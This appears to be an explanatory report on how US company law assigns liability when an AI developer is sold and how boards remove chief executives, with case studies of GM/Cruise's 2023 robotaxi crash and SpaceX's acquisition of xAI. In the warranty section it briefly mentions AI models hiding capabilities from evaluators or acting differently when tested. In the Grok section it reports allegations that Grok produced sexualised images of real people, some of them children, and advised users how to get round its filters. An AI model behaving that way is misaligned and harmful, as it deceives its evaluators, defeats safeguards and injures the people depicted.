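# Who answers for an AI system after its developer is sold, and how boards judge and remove a chief executive over safety

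## The basic rules on buying a company and dismissing its chief executive

An AI company can be sold in several legal forms, and the form determines much of what the buyer takes on. The buyer may receive models that customers use every day, the staff who know how those models misbehave, and lawsuits over harm from before the sale. In the United States, state company law governs most of this and also determines who can dismiss a chief executive. In a young AI company, the chief executive is often also a founder (a founder-executive). Delaware law is the usual reference point because most large American companies incorporate there and its specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, hears many of the leading disputes.

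Containment means the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system's actions, outputs and model files within the limits its developer has set. Model files are mainly the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An inherited system is an AI model or product that existed before a change of ownership and that a company still holds or runs afterwards. Containment depends on people as well as software, and a sale can leave the model files and the people who contained the system at different companies.

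### Four forms of deal

In a full merger, the target (the company up for sale) merges into the acquirer (the company buying it) and stops existing. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 259. Status, rights, liabilities, of constituent and surviving or resulting corporations* (2025), all of the target's property, including its model files, passes to the surviving company. So do its debts, liabilities and duties, which creditors can enforce as though the survivor had incurred them. The survivor also becomes the employer of the target's staff, although nobody can force a researcher to stay. This form of acquisition is the best one for people with claims against the target, because they can collect from all of the acquirer's assets.

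Buyers often want to avoid that, and they can easily do so by setting up an empty shell company and merging it into the target. The shell disappears, the target survives, and the acquirer owns all the target's shares. Lawyers call this a reverse triangular merger, and JD Supra, a legal news service, lists it among the most common deal structures. In the forward version, the target merges into the acquirer's subsidiary, which then takes on everything the target had under § 259. Either way, the acquired business stays in a company separate from the acquirer. Buying all the shares directly from their holders has the same result as the reverse version, changing only the target's owner and leaving liabilities, contracts, staff and model files inside the target.

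*Delaware Court Rules on Reverse Triangular Mergers and Anti-Assignment Provisions* (Gallardo, 2013) reports that the court in Meso Scale Diagnostics v. Roche rejected an argument business partners sometimes make, that a change of owner assigns their contract to someone else. Roche had bought BioVeris through a reverse triangular merger, and BioVeris was bound by a licence agreement that prohibited assignment "by operation of law or otherwise" without consent. The plaintiffs alleged that BioVeris lost all 200 of its employees and its Maryland site within months, so the merger effectively transferred the business. The judge found this plausible enough to hear in 2011, but rejected it in 2013 because a company that survives a merger still owns what it owned before and has assigned nothing. Delaware courts have treated forward mergers differently, and federal courts in California and New Jersey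 have treated even reverse mergers as assignments. A cloud provider or data supplier that wants a say in who controls an AI lab should therefore ask for a clause that expressly covers change of control.

In an asset purchase, the buyer chooses which of the seller's assets to buy. The purchase contract lists them, including any model weights, code, trademarks and chips, and the seller keeps everything else. When the sale covers all or substantially all of the seller's property, the Delaware Code's *§ 271. Sale, lease or exchange of assets* requires approval from the seller's board and from holders of a majority of its voting shares. The seller's contracts with others transfer only where their terms permit, which can require consent from each customer or data supplier. Employees keep working for the seller until they accept an offer from the buyer. The seller keeps its old liabilities and receives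 cash or shares in the buyer as payment.

*The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes licence-and-hire deals, in which a large technology company hires a start-up's founders and best engineers and licenses its technology without buying the company. The larger company buys no shares or only a minority of them. In March 2024, Microsoft took on almost all of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid about $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of legal claims over the mass hiring. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept AI three months later, and Nvidia spent over $900 million on one with the chip start-up Enfabrica in September 2025. These deals are attractive because they are fast. With no transfer of control, the parties skip the antitrust filing and waiting period that large acquisitions trigger. The Federal Trade Commission,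 an American antitrust agency, opened inquiries into the Microsoft and Amazon deals, but both appear to have stalled after the change of presidential administration.

Hutchinson is concerned with investors, who get part of the licence fee and so have less reason to sue the board. For injured people, the start-up still exists and still owes whatever it owed. It also still owns its model, since many of these licences are non-exclusive, but the people who understood that model have left. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, observes that such deals often hollow out the company left behind. Two companies can end up holding the same system, while the old liabilities stay with the one whose staff is depleted.

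### When an asset buyer inherits old liabilities

American law has a long-standing general rule that the buyer of a company's assets does not take on the company's debts merely by owning those assets. The law firm Reed Smith finds the rule in the Supreme Court's decision in Fogg v. Blair (1890). Successor liability is the set of rules under which a buyer must answer for harm caused by the business it bought. In an asset purchase, it consists mostly of exceptions to the general rule.

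Four traditional exceptions can make the buyer of a company's assets liable for the seller's obligations. The buyer may have agreed, expressly or by implication, to assume the liability. The sale may have been a fraud to put assets out of creditors' reach. It may have been a de facto merger, in which the seller exchanges its business for shares in the buyer and then dissolves, without the paperwork of a formal merger. Or the buyer may be a mere continuation of the seller, in effect the same company under a new registration. Cupp and Frost's *Successor Liability for Defective Products* explains that, on the traditional view, neither a de facto merger nor a mere continuation exists unless the seller's shareholders also hold shares in the buyer, so a buyer that pays cash usually avoids liability on these two grounds.

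Some courts look more at the business than at its owners. Reed Smith reports that in Avamer 57 Fee v. Hunter Boot USA, a 2025 New York appeal over unpaid rent, the judges asked whether the seller had transferred substantially all its assets, whether it had effectively ceased to exist, and whether the buyer kept nearly the same name, people and operations. They let the landlord pursue two buyers that had acquired assets but no shares.

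A buyer of an AI lab is likely to match much of that list, because the product name, the running service and the engineers are what make the lab worth buying. Keeping the engineers strengthens the argument that the buyer is the old company carrying on. This gives the buyer an incentive to let them go, even though they are probably the people best able to contain the system they built.

A minority of states go further for defective products. Under the "continuity of enterprise" approach, a court can hold a cash buyer liable if the business continued under new owners. Under the "product line" approach, which California's supreme court adopted in Ray v. Alad Corp. (1977), a court can hold the buyer liable if it keeps selling the product line that caused the harm. In a 1999 article, Cupp counted eighteen states that followed the traditional rule and thirteen that followed one of the wider rules,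 though the thirteen had more people (43% of the US population against 38%). That count is old. Courts also developed these rules for manufactured goods, so it is uncertain whether they apply to AI models.

Cupp and Frost favour the wider rules because a buyer that expects to pay for old defects will offer less for the company, which pushes the cost of harm back to whoever caused it. In response to Cupp's 1999 article, the legal scholar Richard Epstein had objected that owners might sell the business in pieces and liquidate the rest, leaving victims with nobody to sue. Licence-and-hire deals look rather like the piecemeal sales Epstein described, although the motive Hutchinson identifies is antitrust, not liability.

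### When a parent company has to pay

After a share purchase or triangular merger, the acquirer becomes a parent company, and under limited liability a parent does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts. The leading modern statement of this rule is the US Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). The federal government wanted CPC International to pay for cleaning up industrial waste from its subsidiary's chemical plant. The trial court had agreed, largely because CPC chose the subsidiary's directors and placed its own officials in the executive posts. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because any owner chooses its company's directors.

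It left two routes to the parent's money. A court may "pierce the corporate veil", which means disregarding the separation between the companies, when the owner has misused the corporate form, most notably for fraud. Sidley's *The Court of Chancery Breaks New Ground in Allowing “Reverse” Veil Piercing* lists what Delaware judges consider: whether the subsidiary was insolvent or had too little capital, whether owner and company mixed their funds or ignored corporate formalities, and whether the subsidiary was a mere façade. Judges also look for fraud or injustice. The list comes from Manichaean Capital v. Exela Technologies (2021). In that case, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Allows “Reverse Veil-Piercing” Theory To Proceed* (2021), former shareholders alleged that the acquirer had diverted money from the target's subsidiaries after the merger, and the court let part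 of their case go forward.

A parent can also be liable without piercing. In Bestfoods the Court held that a parent is liable in its own right if it managed the plant's waste disposal itself or made the decisions about environmental compliance. The case concerned a pollution statute, but parents are generally liable for their own conduct, and this route may matter more with AI. If the parent's engineers move the subsidiary's model onto the parent's servers, loosen a safety filter and release the result to the parent's customers, a person whom the model then injures can sue the parent over what it did after closing (when ownership passes). SpaceX's purchase of xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, raises the question of a parent's own liability in practice. Statutes on AI models can add further duties.

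A buyer may also have a duty to warn about products the target sold before closing, although courts do not presume one. In Holland v. FCA US, summarised in the National Law Review's *Sixth Circuit Limits Successor Liability For Product Defects* (2016), owners of rust-prone cars sued the manufacturer's successor for failing to warn them. They lost, partly because they had not shown a sufficient economic relationship with the successor and partly because no warning would have stopped the rust. The second reason would be weaker for a dangerous AI model still in use, because a user who hears of the danger can stop using it.

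### What contracts can shift

Buyers bargain over these rules. They start with due diligence, an investigation of the target before signing. Katten's *AI Deals Call for Tailored Approach to Address Hidden Risks*, a law firm's guide from June 2026, advises buyers to establish where the training data came from and which outside software the model depends on. It also warns that a target may retrain its models or alter their safety guardrails between signing and closing, so the buyer should secure a right to approve such changes.

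The seller also gives warranties, which are statements of fact it accepts responsibility for. Reed Smith recommends some that would have been unusual in a software deal a few years ago. The target would state that it has not trained any system to hide its capabilities from evaluators, and that its models contain no mechanism, deliberate or emergent, for recognising a test and behaving differently during it. An honest seller could give the first warranty but might hesitate over the second, because nobody can inspect a large model thoroughly enough to rule such behaviour out. The buyer would also get the right to run its own adversarial tests before closing.

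An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's specified losses. In a company sale, the seller usually promises to reimburse the buyer. Since the seller may spend the money or dissolve, the parties often place part of the price in escrow, an account that a neutral third party holds until a set date. Reed Smith suggests holding the money for 18 to 24 months for AI risks. *Private M&A Deal Trends to Watch* (2026), by the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports that the median escrow in 2025 was 10% of deal value. The median was 11.1% in deals without insurance against false warranties and 2.8% in deals with it.

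That insurance may become harder to get for AI. In *When AI meets RWI in M&A* (2026), Fasken expects closer scrutiny from insurers and possibly blanket exclusions, which would leave buyers relying on indemnities and escrows again. Other kinds of cover are narrowing too. Policyholder Pulse, an insurance law blog, reports that the insurer Berkley has introduced what it calls "absolute" AI exclusions in its directors' and professional liability policies. Mondaq's *A-Eye on Coverage* notes a new optional exclusion for generative AI in standard general liability policies. These exclusions also matter to victims, because an insurer is often the only party with enough money to pay them.

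None of these arrangements reduces what an injured outsider can claim, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. An indemnity settles only whether the buyer or the seller bears the loss in the end. These arrangements don't bind public authorities either. Financier Worldwide's *Inheriting the wind* (2026) gives the example of Nightwing, which bought a cybersecurity business from the defence contractor Raytheon. The government alleged that the business had falsely certified its compliance with security rules years before the purchase, and Nightwing still had to join the settlement in 2025. In criminal matters, an acquirer that reports misconduct within 180 days of closing, cooperates, fixes the problem within a year and gives up the illicit gains can expect the Justice Department not to prosecute it.

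### An invented example

An imaginary lab has $50 million in assets, no insurance and no other debts. Its model causes $400 million of harm. A buyer worth $10 billion then acquires the lab for $50 million in cash. In the last row of the table, the buyer instead pays $100 million for a licence and hires the staff. The victims later win in court.

| Deal form | Who owes the $400 million | What victims can recover |
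|---|---|---|
| No sale | The lab | $50 million |
| Full merger | The buyer | $400 million |
| Share purchase or triangular merger | The lab, now a subsidiary | $50 million, or $400 million if a court pierces the veil |
| Asset purchase | The lab, now holding only cash | $50 million, or $400 million if an exception applies |
| Licence-and-hire deal | The lab, without its key staff | At most $150 million, if the fee stays in the lab |

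No informed buyer would pay $50 million for a company that owes $400 million, so the example assumes the harm was unknown or in dispute at signing, as it could easily be with an AI system. In the full merger, the buyer pays a total of $450 million for assets worth $50 million, and an escrow at the 10% median would return $5 million. In the share purchase, the victims get 12.5% of what they are owed, while the lab's former shareholders keep the $50 million they received for their shares. The victims cannot hold the parent liable for its own conduct, because the harm happened before the purchase.

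The lower figures can also shrink. After an asset sale, the lab may distribute the cash to its shareholders and dissolve. Fox Rothschild's *Potential Limitation of Stockholder Liability* explains that Delaware law then caps each shareholder's liability at the amount that shareholder received. If the company followed an optional court-supervised procedure, claims against shareholders also lapse unless someone sues within the three-year winding-up period. In the licence-and-hire deal, investors will want the fee paid out to them. Creditors can ask a court to reverse payments that left a company insolvent, but they have to find out in time. The lab's remaining $50 million in assets may also be worth much less once nobody there can run the model.

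### Who can dismiss a chief executive

Shareholders own a company, but under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* the board manages it or directs its management. The board normally appoints the chief executive and can remove that person by a vote at a meeting. The default quorum is a majority of all directors, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, three votes can remove the chief executive if only four directors attend. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents, so a chief executive who sits on the board can block removal by that route.

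Shareholders cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. In Schroeder v. Buhannic (2018), the founder of the software company TradingScreen and a relative used a majority of the common shares to declare that they had dismissed and replaced the chief executive. The Court of Chancery held that this had no effect because only the board had the power to hire and fire officers, according to Stark and Giovannelli's *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (2018). In 2015, the same court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers directly. The judge thought it would have allowed shareholders to make business decisions that belong to directors, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) reports.

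Shareholders with a majority of the votes can ordinarily remove directors, with or without cause, and replace them with new directors, who can then dismiss the chief executive. After a share purchase or triangular merger, the parent is the only shareholder, so it can do all of this within hours. The parent can then dismiss at will even a founder whom nobody could remove before the sale, subject to any protection the founder negotiated.

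Super-voting shares, which carry several votes each, can give a founder most of the votes with a minority of the shares. If a founder holds 15 of a company's 100 shares, and those 15 carry ten votes each while the other 85 carry one, the founder has 150 of 235 votes, or about 64%. The board may still lawfully dismiss this founder as chief executive, but the founder can then vote out the directors and install others who reverse the decision, and directors who know this may never attempt the dismissal.

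The company's charter can make it harder for shareholders to remove directors. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders may by default remove them only for cause, and where the charter gives one class of shares the right to elect a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Directors cannot remove one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation*. A dismissed chief executive who has a board seat therefore keeps it until shareholders remove them or the term ends, unless some agreement ties the seat to the job. A dismissed founder also keeps their shares and the attached votes, because shares are property, except for any shares the company has a contractual right to take back. Severance pay depends on the employment contract, often on how it defines "cause". TradingScreen's bylaws let the board remove an officer at any time, but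 "without prejudice to the contract rights" of that person. A company may therefore owe a founder a large payment even if the board dismissed them for handling safety badly.

A board may dismiss a chief executive for a broad range of reasons. Directors have an oversight duty to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to its warnings, and some AI companies have written a further purpose into their charters. A public benefit corporation, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Its board could cite the statute if it dismissed a profitable chief executive over safety, but it could also keep a reckless one with little legal risk, since a balancing decision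 stands if it was informed, disinterested and not one that every person of sound judgment would reject. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

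## General Motors and Cruise: a robotaxi accident and a founder's exit

General Motors (GM) bought the San Francisco self-driving start-up Cruise in 2016, three years after its founding, for a reported $1 billion. Cruise stayed a separate company with its own board, chaired by GM's chief executive, Mary Barra. By 2023 GM owned about 79% of Cruise's holding company, and Honda, Microsoft and other outside investors also had stakes. Because Cruise was a limited liability company, its operating agreement, more than Delaware's corporate statute, determined who could remove its managers. Even so, an owner that holds 79% of a subsidiary and chairs its board has most of a parent's usual power over the subsidiary's chief executive.

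Cruise changed chief executives twice under GM. Co-founder Kyle Vogt held the job when GM bought the company, and GM's president, Dan Ammann, replaced him at the start of 2019. Ammann left in December 2021 and Vogt took the job back, according to the court opinion in FindLaw's *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation*. Vogt was again running the company he had co-founded, but without a founder's voting control.

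Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. Its cars were modified Chevrolet Bolts, a GM model. After seven years under GM, the technology was hardly inherited any more, so GM could not blame its faults on a previous owner.

### The accident of 2 October 2023

The fullest public account of the accident is a report that the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote for the boards of Cruise and GM. Cruise filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides in the state (Cruise, 2024). The engineering consultancy Exponent supplied a technical annex.

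At about 9:29 p.m. a woman stepped into a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the lane of an approaching Cruise car and paused in the next lane, where the driver of a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, then fled. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan. Cruise's software had tracked her correctly but had not predicted that she might end up in the car's path. The car began braking a quarter of a second before impact, which slowed it only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

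The car then stopped for less than a tenth of a second. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the software was set to pull the car over to the edge of the road. Just before impact, the laser sensors that fed the collision detector picked up only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car, so it treated the collision as a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map also mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not recognise the spot as a place to stop.

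The car drove on for about 20 feet with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction, and not because it had detected her. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

Pulling over after a crash was meant to limit harm by getting a damaged car out of traffic, but it hurt someone because the software was acting on incorrect information. Exponent judged this stage more harshly than the collision because an attentive human driver would have known that something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

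### What Cruise told regulators and the press

Cruise employees knew about the dragging before they briefed any official in a meeting. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, described it in an internal channel with 77 employees. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six senior leaders, including Vogt, about it, and senior leaders discussed it at a 6:45 meeting.

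By then, Cruise's leaders had spent the night dealing with early news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Vogt wanted the reports corrected, and according to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed, he insisted on approving every video and statement for the media. He had staff make a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, though Cruise never used it. When the leaders learned of the dragging, they considered changing the company's public statement but decided against it. Well into the afternoon, Cruise staff showed reporters a video that ended at the moment of impact. They also falsely told some reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

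Cruise had a different plan for officials. Employees would play the full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, and wait for questions. While preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, one of Cruise's lawyers called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it in the meeting. Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and at one point he paused the video at the collision to take questions and never restarted it.

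| Authority | What happened on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video broke up; Cruise did not mention the dragging | Received it that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which video it played | Received it on 13 October |
| CPUC | Phone call; Cruise did not mention the dragging and says it offered the video, which the CPUC's analyst denies | Received it on 19 October |
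| San Francisco transport, police and fire departments | Video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Saw it at the meeting |

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also failed to mention the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of events before, during and after a crash. Cruise had given the job to a paralegal, who did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report on 3 October. The ten-day update repeated his account and said there was nothing new. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to NHTSA until 3 November, after GM had pressed for it.

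The DMV, which issued Cruise's driverless permits, learned of the dragging from another agency. At a meeting on 16 October, a DMV official accused Cruise of misleading them. On the morning of 24 October, Vogt telephoned the DMV's director in what he later called a "Hail Mary" attempt to prevent a suspension, but the DMV suspended the permits that day.

### An outside law firm judges the executives

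Directors who have to judge a chief executive get most of their information about the company from that person's own staff, so boards often hire an outside law firm to investigate. OpenAI's board used WilmerHale for a similar purpose after it dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Cruise and GM hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the suspension. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

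Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Nobody had been in charge of telling officials the facts. More than 200 people had passed through the online "war room", yet Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team within a day. After the suspension, Vogt complained to the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, that he had received inconsistent reports of what staff had told the DMV. The firm responded that, even if true, this showed why Cruise needed new leaders.

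The firm was lenient on intent, finding that the evidence did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash and had played it for city officials, and the firm thought it implausible that the same people would have tried to hide it from the DMV. That argument is reasonable, but it is stronger for the video than for the written reports. The firm had also heard second-hand that employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and that one had said "we dodged a bullet".

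Ten months later, in November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, a criminal charge described in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024). The admission does not flatly contradict the law firm, because the charge concerned the first written report and a company can have many reasons to settle. But a board that had adopted the firm's view of intent in January would have taken a kinder view of Cruise's conduct than Cruise itself did in November. The firm's factual findings held up better. In 2025 a federal judge relied partly on them in deciding that investors had plausibly accused Vogt of knowingly misleading the public.

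The investigation also did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars or operations, which the firm left to engineers, and Exponent looked only at the one accident. The boards could learn from the investigation how Vogt had behaved in a crisis, but not whether he had managed risk adequately in the years before. The firm interviewed no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that GM was one of the firm's clients, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's.

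### Who left and who paid

Two days after the suspension Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in early November it recalled 950 cars to update their software. Vogt resigned on 19 November. In mid-December Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, and nine executives lost their jobs, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Quinn Emanuel had been briefing both boards orally since the autumn and had advised them to evaluate the senior leaders, so its work influenced the departures before outsiders could read it.

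The penalties took longer. In January 2024 Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 to settle a case that could have led to a fine of $1.5 million (Fortune, 2024). The final penalty was $112,500. NHTSA's *Consent Order* followed in September. In November Cruise settled the criminal case through a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a charge while the company keeps its promises.

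| Date | Matter | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | CPUC case over withheld information | Cruise | $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | NHTSA case over incomplete crash reports | Cruise | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of supervision |
| November 2024 | Federal charge of providing a false record | Cruise | Admission, $500,000 fine, compliance programme |
| February 2026 | Investors' remaining claims against GM and its executives | GM, Barra and two others | Dismissed |
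| Undecided | Investors' claims over statements about the accident | Cruise and Vogt | Request for class certification, May 2026 |

The three public penalties total about $2.1 million, which is tiny for a company that investors' lawyers say was worth about $30 billion in 2021. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more. Cruise also settled privately with the injured woman, for between $8 million and $12 million according to press reports.

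Cruise, rather than GM, paid the penalties and made the admission, as one would expect given a parent's limited liability, but NHTSA still involved GM. Its order requires Cruise to meet the agency every 90 days, and Cruise promised that GM representatives would attend. Cruise also stated that GM had committed to using its "reasonable best efforts" to support compliance. By its terms, the order binds Cruise's parents and successors, and Cruise gave up any defence based on a later change in its corporate structure. GM was not a party to the order, so a court might have had to decide how far the clause on parents and successors reached. Still, a regulator that expects a company to be sold or absorbed can write the order with that in mind.

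The precaution soon looked sensible, because on 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition, and would move the technical work into driver assistance for ordinary cars. The deferred prosecution agreement's term ends in November 2027, almost three years after that announcement.

### The investors' suit

GM's shareholders also filed a securities class action, seeking compensation for their own losses rather than suing on the company's behalf, as in a derivative suit. The plaintiffs alleged that GM, Cruise and several executives had exaggerated what the cars could do, and that Cruise and Vogt had hidden the dragging from the public. They said GM's share price fell by about 2.3%, 4.8% and 3% as the truth came out in three stages.

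The judge's first ruling, in March 2025, let the claims about the accident go ahead against Cruise and Vogt. It also rejected the argument that Barra and two other GM executives were liable because they controlled Cruise. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the investors had to show that the executives took part in running Cruise and had the power to control the misleading statements. Holding a senior position at GM or chairing Cruise's board was not enough.

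In February 2026, the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM, accepting that they rested on statements that GM and its executives had not made. Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026) is an account by GM's lawyers, but Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) describes the outcome the same way. The rest of the case continues, and Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al* reports that investors have asked the judge to let them proceed as a class.

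The reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in Bestfoods, where a parent was liable only for its own actions. It also gives parent companies an uncomfortable incentive to stay out of a subsidiary's safety disclosures, because a parent whose executives take charge of them may find it harder to argue later that it had no control over them.

### Whether GM's control made a difference

GM's ownership arguably made accountability quick. Vogt left 26 days after the suspension, and much of the senior team followed less than a month later. A founder with super-voting shares could have fought these departures. GM also directly improved at least one disclosure. Bleich had not reviewed the first two reports to NHTSA, and he asked to see them after speaking with GM. One of Cruise's lawyers still thought the third report could leave out the dragging, but Cruise included it after GM pressed again. By January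 2024 Craig Glidden, a senior GM lawyer, was signing Cruise's filings as its president.

The three weeks before that reflect less well on GM. On 3 October Cruise's leaders decided to keep an incomplete public statement and leave the cars on the road. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. GM may have been asking hard questions throughout, but Quinn Emanuel's report contains no sign of it, which is why Smith's objection matters. The report does state that Cruise largely operated independently of GM. The visible interventions (the outside investigation, the corrected report and the change of leaders) all came after the DMV shut the service down.

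The two readings are reasonably compatible. GM's control meant that nobody at Cruise could stop it from installing new leaders once it wanted them, but it gave GM's directors no reason to want them sooner. A majority stake and the chair of the board did not in themselves give GM a way to find out what had happened in a crash the night before. Regulators supplied the pressure that seems to have been missing inside the company.

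### The accident or the silence

Vogt might have lost his job even if Cruise had told everyone about the dragging on the first morning, because the accident alone would have caused serious trouble. One of the DMV's two grounds for suspending the permits was that the car's behaviour suggested Cruise's vehicles could not respond safely when a pedestrian was involved. NHTSA's investigation also covered three other incidents with pedestrians. Vogt was directly involved in the safety decisions too. When engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, he and West decided that the data did not justify it, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case".

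Even so, the failure to disclose probably did more to end his time as chief executive. By early November Cruise had a software change that it said would have kept the car still, so the technical fault looked fixable, but the lost trust was harder to repair. All three public penalties were for what Cruise had told the authorities or left out, not for the collision or the dragging. The removals of senior staff centred on the legal, government affairs and communications teams. Quinn Emanuel made a point of saying that Wood, the engineer whose connection failed, should not have been responsible for informing regulators.

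Vogt had not attended the briefings where the omissions happened, but he had demanded control over what the public heard and had left subordinates to deal with the regulators. Several of those subordinates did not know the facts. Any link between this conduct and his exit is an inference, because he resigned two months before the investigation report came out and neither board had to state publicly why he should go.

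## SpaceX and xAI: the liabilities that came with Grok

On 2 February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI, his AI company, which had developed the Grok chatbot and had owned the social media platform X since March 2025. Musk controlled both companies, so he remained in charge of xAI after the sale. At Cruise, by contrast, the parent company could replace the founder. SpaceX also inherited a scandal over Grok, which in the previous weeks had produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Authorities in several countries were investigating.

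### A purchase that kept xAI separate

Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* describes a triangular merger that ran through two intermediary companies in Nevada and left xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. SpaceX paid 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI's shareholders could defer tax on the exchange until they sold their SpaceX shares.

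The merger structure also removed any doubt about whether xAI's lenders could demand early repayment, as bond contracts often allow when a company changes hands. xAI had taken on $12 billion of debt when it acquired X and had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, thought xAI's contracts would probably have allowed a sale to a Musk affiliate anyway.

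The corporate lawyer Gary Simon told Reuters that when an acquired company becomes a subsidiary, its earlier liabilities do not "necessarily" become the parent's. Reuters went further and wrote that the deal protects SpaceX from "any legal liability" of xAI's. Simon's wording is safer, because a parent is still liable for its own conduct and a court can pierce the corporate veil, which makes the parent liable for the subsidiary's obligations.

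A parent company can also give up this protection when that suits it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its June stock market listing, includes the group's accounts for 31 March. They show only $27 million of X's notes remaining, alongside a new $20 billion bridge loan to SpaceX. SpaceX had apparently refinanced most of the debt that the merger had kept separate from it. People harmed by Grok lack the bargaining power that lenders have to get such treatment.

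The subsidiary has changed its name twice since the sale, first to SpaceXAI and then, in October 2026, to SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. A company remains the same legal entity with the same debts after a name change, but the court papers become harder to follow. New Mexico, for instance, sued both "X.AI Corp." and "SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC".

### The images and the official response

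Grok's image generation and editing tools became available to all users in December 2025, according to Virginia's lawsuit, as summarised in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted many of the results publicly on X.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports the group's estimate that Grok generated and posted millions of sexualised images between December 2025 and January 2026, more than 20,000 of them depicting children. The group extrapolated these figures from a random sample of 20,000 images. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on far fewer images in that sample.

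xAI first limited the tools to paying subscribers, which in Virginia's view "simply made that generation profitable". In mid-January it said it had restricted image editing and blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters found in early February, about when the sale closed, that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users stated that the subjects had not consented.

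Virginia argues that these were design choices. It says that most large AI developers built their products to refuse sexualised images, while Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. The state's investigators also say Grok advised users on how to get around its own filters. SpaceXSI blames "bad actors" who broke its terms of service, and says it tightened its protections promptly and reports offenders to the police.

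American officials wrote to xAI before they sued. On 16 January, California's attorney general demanded that the company immediately stop creating and distributing the material, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A group of 35 attorneys general then sent a joint letter, and the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI* lists its four demands. They wanted to know how xAI would make Grok incapable of producing such images, remove the existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content. Oregon and New Mexico signed the letter and later sued.

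### Who is suing whom

Baltimore sued xAI in March 2026 under the city's consumer protection law. It accused the company of promoting Grok as a safe general-purpose assistant, according to Insurance Journal (2026). More than a dozen individuals have also sued, and states began suing in November.

| Claimant | Date | Defendants | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jess Asato, a British MP | Defence dated 29 October 2026 | SpaceXSI | Privacy and data protection |
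| Four American advocacy groups | November 2026 | Two SpaceXSI companies and other AI developers | Unfair competition |
| Virginia and Oregon | 23 November 2026 | SpaceX, X, SpaceXSI and other Musk companies | Consumer protection |
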